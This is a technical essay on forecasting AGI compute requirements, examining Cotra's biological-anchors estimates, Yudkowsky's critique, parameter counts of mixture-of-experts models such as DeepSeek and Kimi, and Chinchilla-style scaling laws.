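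Cotra's figure is in FLOP per "subjective second", which Epoch AI explains is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A person reads three or four words a second. This measure differs from FLOP/s because a computer can run the same model faster or slower. A model that used 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but read 1,000 times as fast would use the same FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

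Hardware this fast already existed when Cotra wrote. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. Cotra therefore could not use runtime compute alone to forecast the date of AGI, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done.

### The energy comparison

Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody would predict when AGI will arrive from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. One could object that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He replies that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that we overlook this only because we know how both use energy but not how either uses computation.

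The argument works against anyone who thinks that matching the brain on one number is enough. But the energy a program uses depends on the hardware, while the number of operations it needs depends on the algorithm. We can move a program to a chip that uses a tenth of the energy and get exactly the same answers. If we allow it only a tenth of its operations, it will usually fail to finish unless someone finds a better algorithm.

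Energy has also never held AI back. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* points out that if a brain-like program used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, the electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. But a shortage of computation did hold robots back. Moravec recalls that the computers available to robotics stayed near a million operations per second until about 1990. By the mid-1990s they were a hundred times faster, and robots began to do previously impossible things, such as driving long distances at speed. McCarthy may have been right that some program would have worked on the old machines, but nobody found it.

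Scientists can measure the brain's 20 watts of power, but its 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what some computer program would need to match the brain. The comparison with AGI therefore depends on a program that nobody has written.

### Two unknown quantities

Yudkowsky's deeper point is that we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so we have no reason to expect them to use similar amounts. He puts this as a proverb, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." In a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he added that learning almost any detail about either would make the comparison look worse (Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021)). He said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that supported this, but he would not describe them because he thought publishing a correct idea would be dangerous.

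Ngo replied that, in his own experience, studying the details had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once found it persuasive that AI's abilities would take off very quickly because human abilities had done so by evolutionary standards. He came to think that a sudden cultural shift had caused part of the human takeoff and that nothing similar would happen when developers train AI. However, he had lost confidence in an analogy between human biology and AI, which is the kind of analogy that Yudkowsky says will not survive closer study.

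The two amounts would be related if the task largely determined how much computation it takes. Vision offers a rough test, because we have both a working program and an estimate for the brain. If the whole brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle case assigns 10^11 to 10^12 of that to classifying images. The image classifier used 10^10. It was less reliable than people, and the brain's share is a guess, but the two figures differ by only 10 to 100 times when they might have differed by many orders of magnitude.

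The retina gives Yudkowsky better support. Moravec's program and the neural networks model the same piece of tissue, but the computation they need differs by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Part of the difference arises because the networks model the tissue more fully, and part may come from wasteful design. If two programs for half a millimeter of nerve cells can differ this much, a range of only a factor of ten or a hundred around 10^15 is too narrow for AGI.

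### Slow neurons and the limits of physics

Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that someone with enough knowledge could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain. One reason is that a chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence every second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. The brain can therefore fit only about 100 sequential steps into an act such as recognizing a face, and it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

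A fast serial machine can do the work of many slow parallel ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. Suppose we want to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. A fast machine can compare it with the middle name, discard half the list and repeat, finishing in about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step has to compare all million names at once. Some of the brain's computation may be of this second kind, which takes so many operations only because neurons are slow.

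The argument is sound as a claim about what is possible, but it applies less to today's language models than one might expect, because they also do most of their computation in parallel. To produce one token, they pass data through tens of layers with a few steps each, so the sequence of steps is not much longer than the brain's. They get long sequences by writing many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before.

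His other reason is that biology is inefficient. By his estimate, the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum at its temperature, largely because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every pulse. Evolution has had far longer to improve neurons than to improve the "software" of general intelligence, so he thinks the software is very unlikely to be close to perfect.

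This evidence is less direct, because distance from the thermodynamic limit measures how much energy each operation wastes, and a brain with perfectly efficient neurons would still perform the same operations. Inferring that the brain's software is wasteful because its neurons are is a guess about evolution, though a reasonable one. Karnofsky would not bet that an AGI built in the coming decades will run software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

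Both reasons suggest that an AGI needs less than 10^15, whereas Cotra adjusts the estimate upward. All three points can be right, because Yudkowsky is describing what an expert builder could achieve and Cotra is estimating what the first builders will achieve. Yudkowsky says that the first AGI might use more hardware than a brain or less, and that we can't even call the two equally likely.

### What the brain proves

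The simplest defense of these estimates is that the human brain is generally intelligent and runs on 20 watts, so general intelligence can't require an enormous machine. An estimate in FLOP/s also depends on Carlsmith's judgement that 10^15 operations per second can reproduce what matters in the brain. If he is right, some program that runs at that rate would be an AGI, but we still wouldn't know how to find it.

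In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec tries to close this gap by arguing that evolution found such a program without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power should be able to find one too. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of spiders. The real Moravec was still making such comparisons in 2004. His company's self-navigating vehicles then ran on about a billion operations per second, which by his figures gave them about as much computing power as a guppy.

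Karnofsky defends the 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 by its results. He argues that most people in 1988 would have said it was nowhere close. When he replied to Yudkowsky in 2021, his own median was around 2060, and he thought the forecast looked impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building. He added that it should look even better to Yudkowsky, who seemed to expect AGI sooner than Karnofsky did.

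This judgement of the date is fair, and the later date of 2028 would make Moravec's forecast look better. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 10^13, because Moravec's method left out the computation needed for training, and a forecast date can be roughly right because errors offset each other.

### The runtime compute of a present model

We can now compare these figures with models that people actually use. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. At 2 operations per active parameter, it performs 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. At a reading speed of four tokens a second, that comes to:

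2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4 ≈ 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is about 3,400 times less than the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and about 34,000 times less than Cotra's figure for a transformative model. The Tamil model from October 2026 uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which is 50,000 times less than the brain estimate. A model running at reading speed would need 125 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s.

Where such a model does a task as well as a person, the task doesn't require 10^15 FLOP/s. A pocket calculator does long division better than people with far less computation, but language models are better evidence because they handle so many kinds of work, including much that people once thought required general intelligence. They match people on only some tasks, though, and the estimate for the brain has to cover the others too, along with seeing and controlling a body. It also includes learning, whereas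 a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs. If DeepSeek-V3 learned from every token it processed, it would need roughly three times as much computation.

Reading speed is also a poor standard for hard problems, because a model can write a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts. Carlsmith's Putnam example gives a better comparison. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations in the six hours of the exam. DeepSeek-V3 could write about 290 million tokens with the same computation, ignoring the extra computation needed to process long texts. A model of this size would use about a hundredth of the brain's estimated computation if it earned a perfect score with a few million tokens, and more than the brain if it needed billions.

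## Estimating the number of parameters

A forecaster who has estimated runtime compute still needs to know how many parameters the system would have, because the compute needed for training depends on both. Brains have no parameters to count, so Cotra derived the number from her estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s and the typical design of neural networks in 2020.

### From computation to parameters

The derivation needs two ratios. One is the number of operations a network performs per parameter in a single forward pass, in which data goes through the network once from input to output. This ratio is 2 for a dense language model of any size. It differs between designs, but within a design it usually stays about the same as the network grows. Cotra put it between 1 and 100 for typical networks. Some image-processing networks went higher, but she thought a transformative model would be more like language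 models.

She also needed the number of forward passes per second a model would make at human speed, and thought 0.1 to 10 would be enough. Each synapse in the brain carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. People say about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a language model that handled one token per pass would need a few passes a second. People take about 250 milliseconds to react, and fighter pilots about 100, so a model that took one action per pass would need 4 to 10 passes a second.

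Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 by these numbers gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. The middle of that range, counting in powers of ten, is 10^15. Cotra set her central estimate somewhat lower because she expected researchers to economize on parameters, since a smaller network needs less training data. She divided by about 30:

10^16 / 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

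For simplicity, she gave the parameter count the same spread as the runtime compute and shifted it down by this factor. Her distribution therefore leaves out uncertainty about the ratio between the two, although her range for that ratio covers a factor of 10,000.

The result is close to the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, but this is little independent evidence that parameters correspond to synapses. Carlsmith reached his main estimate by multiplying the number of synapses by signals per second and FLOP per signal. Cotra divided that estimate by passes per second and FLOP per parameter, using similar ranges, which nearly undoes his multiplication.

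### Counting from the genome

Cotra also considered an estimate with far fewer parameters, which she called the genome anchor. It keeps the 10^16 FLOP/s but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, which is 400,000 times fewer than 3 × 10^14. The idea is that evolution searched through genomes, which are short descriptions from which large brains grow, rather than through all the ways to wire a large brain, and engineers might be able to do the same.

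Whether a model's parameters correspond to the genome or to the synapses depends on what training does. If training resembles a person's upbringing, it adjusts connections in a brain that already exists, so the synapses are the natural counterpart. The genome is the natural counterpart if training resembles evolution instead. A forecaster therefore has to know something about the method to choose between them. Biologists know the length of the genome far more precisely than anyone knows the brain's FLOP/s, but that precision doesn't make the genome the right anchor.

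Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. A model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that ran at 10^16 FLOP/s would perform about 13 million operations per parameter per second, while her range for existing networks went up to only 1,000. Researchers can build an ordinary network with little understanding of how the brain works, because training fills in the details. If they removed all but a tiny fraction of the parameters, they would have to supply the missing structure themselves, as people do in ordinary programming. She also argued that if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them for language and games, because they would need much less training compute. Even if someone found the right design, nobody knew whether training by many small adjustments could find good parameter values for it.

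Mice provided a rough test of the genome anchor, because their genome is about as long as ours. Cotra supposed that a model running at 10^11 FLOP/s might be large enough to learn new video games as well as a person does. If it had one parameter per byte of mouse genome and needed one hour-long example per parameter, training it would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $2.25 million at 2020 prices. Training an ordinary network for the same job would have cost about $200 million. By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complicated games within minutes of play. If $2.25 million had been enough, somebody probably would have succeeded. This counts against the genome anchor, though it depends on the guess that 10^11 FLOP/s is enough.

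### How the ratio depends on the architecture

Cotra acknowledged that her ratio was only a rough regularity among existing networks. A designer could change it by choosing a different kind of layer. A layer that connects each of 10,000 inputs to each of 10,000 outputs has 10^8 parameters and performs 2 × 10^8 operations, or 2 per parameter. A convolutional layer, the standard component of older image-recognition networks, slides a small filter across the picture to look for the same pattern everywhere. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has 9 parameters, and applying it at 10,000 positions takes 180,000 operations, or 20,000 per parameter. The ratio for a whole network is much lower because later layers usually work on shrunken versions of the picture.

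A language model can reuse parameters too, by passing its data through the same layers several times. If it runs every layer ten times, it performs 20 operations per parameter per token instead of 2. To match the genome anchor at four tokens a second, it would have to use each parameter about 1.7 million times per token.

Deep Blue was a more extreme case. Its programmers wrote the formula for judging a position but left some of the weights open, such as how much a safe king is worth compared with control of the center. The system then set those weights by analyzing thousands of master games. Nearly all its computation went into searching through possible moves, which required no learned parameters. Inferring Deep Blue's parameter count from its operations per second, using the ratio for neural networks, would therefore have given a number that was far too high.

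### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, have more parameters relative to computation than the usual ratio. The designer replaces large blocks of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky used this design to illustrate how Cotra's estimate might fail. He imagined engineers learning to train "slices of brains" on fewer examples, instead of entire brains on many. He argued that even a change this modest would upset her calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. But he added that the design's success was "not my mainline prediction", and that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising.

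Developers of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have since adopted it. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, it has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3 and with models described in their developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The last column gives the number of operations divided by the total number of parameters, counting 2 operations for each active parameter.

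| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.06 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 0.03 reading, 0.06 writing |
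| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 0.12 |

Every ratio in the last column is at most one-eighth of the lower end of Cotra's range of 1 to 100. She expected researchers to raise the ratio to save on parameters, but they lowered it to save on computation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no single ratio, because most input text skips nearly all the computation in the upper half of its layers, while output text goes through all of them. It has another 196 billion parameters, not included in the table, in a memory called Engram that it uses sparingly.

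The trend has limits. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with more experts, choosing among them and moving data between chips takes more effort. Each expert also receives fewer tokens, which chips handle inefficiently, so at some point the theoretical saving no longer makes the model faster. Training can also go wrong. The American company Arcee AI built a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 4 of its 256 experts per token. In early runs, some experts dropped out of use and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The company solved this with a new way of balancing the load between experts and several other changes.

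We can redo Cotra's step with these models. A model that used 10^16 FLOP/s to process four tokens a second would have 1.25 × 10^15 active parameters. If it had 27 parameters in total for each active one, as Kimi K3 does, it would have about 3.4 × 10^16, or 100 times her central estimate. The genome anchor starts from the same 10^16 FLOP/s but gives a parameter count 45 million times lower than this total.

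Yudkowsky was right that a change within deep learning could break the link between computation and parameters, but he expected too little from this one. Contrary to his description, developers train all the experts together and use more data than before. The change affects Cotra's estimate less if we read it as a count of active parameters, since the ratio of 2 still holds for those. But she wanted the parameter count mainly to estimate how much training data a model needs. She derived her formula for networks that use all their parameters at once, so it doesn't settle whether to use the active count or the total.

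### How much a parameter can store

A network must store in its parameters any facts it recalls without looking them up, so the parameters' storage capacity sets a minimum size for the network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a study by a researcher at the company Pine AI, draws on two measurements of this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) used synthetic facts and found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter under ideal training. Morris and colleagues (2025) separated what GPT-style models had memorized from the general patterns they had learned, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Present models may have little room to store more per parameter, since Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3's parameters in a 4-bit format.

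Cotra's genome anchor counts one parameter for each byte (8 bits) of the genome. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, its 7.5 × 10^8 parameters could hold between a quarter and a half of the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits. Correcting for this would raise the anchor two- to fourfold, which is small next to the factor of 1,000 she allowed on either side. The correction also assumes that a network can store instructions for building a brain as efficiently as it stores facts, which nobody has tested.

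The capacity to memorize facts gives less guidance about whether an AGI would need 3 × 10^14 parameters. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 10^12 parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. Kimi K3 has nearly three times that many parameters, and Cotra's model would have 300 times as many. If an AGI did need 3 × 10^14 parameters, it would have to need them for something other than storing encyclopedic facts.

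To calculate the minimum number of parameters for AGI from capacity, we'd need to know how many bits an AGI must store in them. A system that can search the web or a database can look up most facts instead of storing them, as people do, so the number of bits depends on the method too.

### Fewer parameters for the same performance

The number of parameters a model needs for a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this by comparing models with a common reference. They trained six small language models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error on test answers from its parameters and data. They then used larger existing models to fit a curve from error to test score. Working backwards from any model's score, through the curve and then the formula, gives the number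 of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same score. Dividing that number by the model's actual number of parameters gives its "capability density". A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, which Meta released in February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By 2024 the best small models had reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so in that time a model half the size could match the previous best.

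Xiao and colleagues point out that much of this gain came from more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Models needed fewer parameters partly because they were trained on more data, so the total requirement fell by less than the parameter count suggests. Some developers also tune their models to the tests, or train on test questions by accident, which raises the measured density. The trend line tracks the densest models rather than typical ones, and its slope depends on which tests are used.

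The trend also shouldn't be extrapolated very far. Halving every 3.3 months would reduce the required number of parameters by a factor of nearly 2,000 in three years, but Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, which is only a tenfold reduction.

Li thinks the trend applies to skills but not to facts. A better method can pack reasoning into fewer parameters, but the founding year of an obscure museum can't be worked out from anything else, so a model can know it only by storing it. To test this, Li gave open-weight models about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 of the models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then compared newer and older models of the same size, using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose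 by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the density trend predicts 1.29. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the active number did, which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts.

Two design choices may exaggerate this result. Li dropped the questions, about 15% of the total, that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right, which strengthens the link between score and size. Li also gave no credit when a model declined to answer. Some newer models decline more often, which could hide a real gain in knowledge.

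DeepSeek's own comparisons avoid some of the problems with tests, because the company evaluated its models under the same conditions. In *DeepSeek-V4*, a version with 284 billion parameters beat the previous generation's 671-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a third of the parameters, or nearly half if we include the Engram memory. The two models also roughly matched on knowledge of the world, which fits Li's view less well. Still, Li's results imply that a model half the size should score only about 5 points lower on facts, a difference that could easily go unnoticed across different tests.

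### Present models beside the estimate

Kimi K3 has about a hundredth of Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters and 3,700 times as many as the genome anchor. If we count only its active parameters, it has about 1/2,900 of Cotra's number. Companies don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but Li estimated them from how many facts the models can reproduce. By this measure, GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, and Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11 trillion. These estimates are shaky because Li had only two open models above a trillion parameters to calibrate them with. If they are roughly right, the largest of these models are 20 to 300 times smaller than Cotra's central estimate and close to the bottom of her range, 10^13.

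Models of this size already do much of the work that she thought networks trained on short tasks could take over, such as writing routine code and assisting with research. Kimi K3 can work through long software projects with little supervision, and it uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3, which in 2020 used all 175 billion of its parameters for each token. So this work doesn't require 3 × 10^14 parameters.

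The remaining weaknesses of the open models are mostly in advanced science. *K2-Horizon* names expert-level scientific reasoning as its model's main gap, and DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash trails "giant models" on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. If Li is right about facts, a shortage of parameters should show up in such tasks, but these weaknesses could equally reflect a shortage of training. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade in the same size class with much more computation in the later stages of training. Its score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

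## Estimating the number of training examples

Cotra also had to estimate how many examples the model would need to train on. She expected larger models to need more examples, and each example to take more computation when the model has to run longer before it gets feedback on its performance.

### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimated training compute as:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the runtime compute, in FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to determine whether a small change to the model helped or hurt its performance. The number of examples is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants estimated from existing networks.

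A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so its H is about a quarter of a second at reading speed. A chess program that learns only from results has to play a whole game before it gets feedback. If a video game showed a blank screen after every frame, H would double, because the model would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same amount.

Cotra's $200 million estimate for a model that learns new video games as well as a person does shows how the formula works. She assumed 3 × 10^9 parameters, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which gives about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, or 22 per parameter. She took each example to be an hour of play, so H is 3,600 seconds. At 10^11 FLOP per second, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Because α is below 1, a larger model needs fewer examples per parameter. With the same constants, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about two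 per parameter.

### Seconds, hours or years

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She found everything from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three classes:

| Horizon | Range | Median | Median training compute (FLOP) | Examples implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 10^14 |
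| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 | 3 × 10^14 |

The last column comes from dividing the training compute by the runtime compute and the median horizon. For the short class:

10^31 / (10^16 × 32) ≈ 3 × 10^13 examples

That is one example for every ten parameters. In the formula, the number of examples doesn't depend on the horizon, so the three rows should show the same number, but they differ by a factor of ten. The constants from the video game calculation give an even higher number, 6.5 × 10^14. Epoch AI's summary lists medians of 10^32 for the short class and 10^37 for the long one, which would reverse the order of the rows. The number of examples in Cotra's estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 20, even if her assumptions are right.

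This matters less than the choice of horizon. The long class requires ten million times as much training compute as the short class. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave 15% of her total weight to short horizons, 30% to medium and 20% to long. The genome anchor also assumes a horizon of years, but it has so few parameters that it needs only about 2 × 10^9 examples. Its median training compute is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which is below the medium class's median.

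### Why the horizon might be long or short

Cotra argued for long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She thought the usual training procedure was far too inefficient to achieve this directly, so developers would probably have to train a model to become a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Comparing how well two models learn requires giving both time to learn something. Evolution improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so she used that length of time as a naive default for H.

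She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behavior before its benefits appear, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn the short steps of reasoning that make up a long decision and then chain them together. Some skills learned on short problems, such as column addition, also work on long ones.

The slow part of a task may also be simple. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20. It beat people because its excellent close combat made up for its mediocre strategy. Cotra thought it more plausible that such techniques would reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

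Real training mixes examples with different horizons, so H has to be an average. Cotra used a simple model of this mix with ten horizons, from 1 second to 10^9 seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction *q* of the examples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on. All the examples left at the end have the longest horizon.

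The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. The average depends mostly on the rarest lessons. With *q* at 0.8, only one example in two million has the 32-year horizon, yet those examples account for more than half of the 15 minutes. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many very slow lessons an AGI needs. Cotra took the small size of the genome as a possible hint that there are few, since a small genome can store little of what evolution learned over such periods.

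### Testing the horizon

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested the idea on a deliberately simple task. A network saw a handwritten digit, guessed which one it was and received a reward immediately if it was right. The researchers adjusted the training algorithm so that it also credited each reward to earlier guesses, over a window of *h* guesses, with *h* between 1 and 256. Those earlier guesses had no effect on the reward, so a longer window added more noise.

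Hilton and colleagues counted the guesses a network needed to reach 99% accuracy. In theory, this number should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, *h*. The results fitted this well except at short horizons and for large networks. Cotra's formula has only the proportional part, so it becomes accurate once the horizon is long enough for that part to dominate. They were unsure whether this happens in realistic tasks. Their experiment also leaves out exploration, although in a long project a learner may have to try for a long time before it does anything worth rewarding.

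The same study found that K varies between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits. Hilton and colleagues suggest that horizon explains much of this difference, but they could not measure the horizon of Dota 2 independently. A forecaster who knew the number of parameters would still need to know K for the task.

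*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, reaches the more negative conclusion, with low confidence, that the horizon can't in practice be used to estimate what transformative AI needs. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so the horizons of the two tasks could differ by a factor of 10^8. But a developer can train a model to run a company mostly on short tasks, with a little training on long ones, so a calculation from the full horizon of the job will overestimate the compute. In the discussion below the post, the researcher suggested keeping Cotra's broad range but leaning toward its short end.

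### Measuring how examples grow with parameters

The best measurements of the exponent α come from language models. Researchers train many small models, record each one's loss, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so an average loss of 1.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18%.

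Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as there was enough data. They also derived two different rules for how much data a larger model should get.

One rule gives the amount of data needed to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much data, so α is 0.74. The other rule gives the model size and amount of data that minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about five times as large and is trained on only twice as much data, so α is 0.37. At Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, the first rule gives about 3 × 10^14 tokens and the second about 2 × 10^12.

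Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement with over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text.
- They fixed several compute budgets and trained models of different sizes with each. For every budget the loss was lowest at some middle size, and they traced how that size grew with the budget.
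- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

The fitted formula has the form:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so α is 1. To test this, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and that ratio became the standard rule of thumb.

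*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier result to measurements that Kaplan and colleagues took before their models had finished training. Training usually makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones near the end, so stopping a long run early gives a worse model than planning a short run from the start. By this account, the mistake made it look better to train larger models for fewer steps.

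*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data behind the new law and found that its fitted formula was also wrong and its confidence intervals were far too narrow. A new fit agreed with the other two methods, so the rule of equal growth still held.

### What the new rule did to the estimate

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens. If one example is one token, that is 200 times the 3 × 10^13 examples implied by Cotra's short-horizon estimate. The figure rose in the two years between the estimates because researchers found a better way to train language models, not because of new knowledge about the brain.

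The effect on training compute depends on what counts as an example. If it is a single token, the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 3 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^15 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

This total equals Cotra's short-horizon median, because there are 200 times as many examples but each takes a quarter of a second instead of 32 seconds. If each example still takes 32 seconds, the total rises to about 2 × 10^33.

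The new rule also exposes a flaw in the forecast's structure. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute, so a given level of performance now took less compute to reach. But because Cotra derived P from the brain and held it fixed, a discovery that models should be smaller and learn from more data raises her estimate. A forecaster could lower P, since a better-trained model can be smaller, but then P would no longer come from the brain.

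*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget, so it is not a requirement. GPT-3 and Gopher used one or two tokens per parameter. Developers now often use far more than 20, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Meta used nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3. The exact balance also has little effect on the compute needed for training. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

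### A scaling law belongs to a method

Researchers can measure a scaling law only for a method they already have. In terms of Yudkowsky's picture, the law shows the hardware that builders need with one state of knowledge, but it can't show what they would need after learning something new.

Kaplan and colleagues say that some of their constants have no "fundamental meaning", because they depend on how text is divided into tokens. The results also depend on the architecture and the type of data. When they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on the same text, the LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones. Hilton and colleagues cite a finding that models of small images need about 20 times as much training as language models of the same size.

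Within one method, though, the scaling laws are stable. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss barely changed. The trends they found held over more than six orders of magnitude, and models trained on one collection of text improved at almost the same rate when tested on others. A forecaster who expects AGI to be a larger transformer has good reason to use these laws, at least near the range in which researchers tested them.

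Cotra's model lies far outside that range. It has about 4,300 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and would need 18 million times the compute. Extrapolating that far turns an error of 0.1 in α into a 2.3-fold error in the number of examples. In games and other tasks, Hilton and colleagues measured exponents equivalent to an α between 0.25 and 1.5, a difference that would change the number of examples 35,000-fold. They warn against taking their exponents literally, and α might turn out to be about 1 in every domain if measured carefully enough, but even skilled teams have measured it incorrectly.

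Predicting where scaling laws will stop working is risky, as an early attempt shows. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their rule for using compute efficiently conflicted with their rule for avoiding overfitting. The first adds data too slowly to satisfy the second as models grow, so the laws had to break down somewhere. They put the limit at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 used more than ten times that much compute, and models kept improving. The supposed limit came from the training recipe, since the conflict disappears under Chinchilla's rule, which increases data as fast as parameters.

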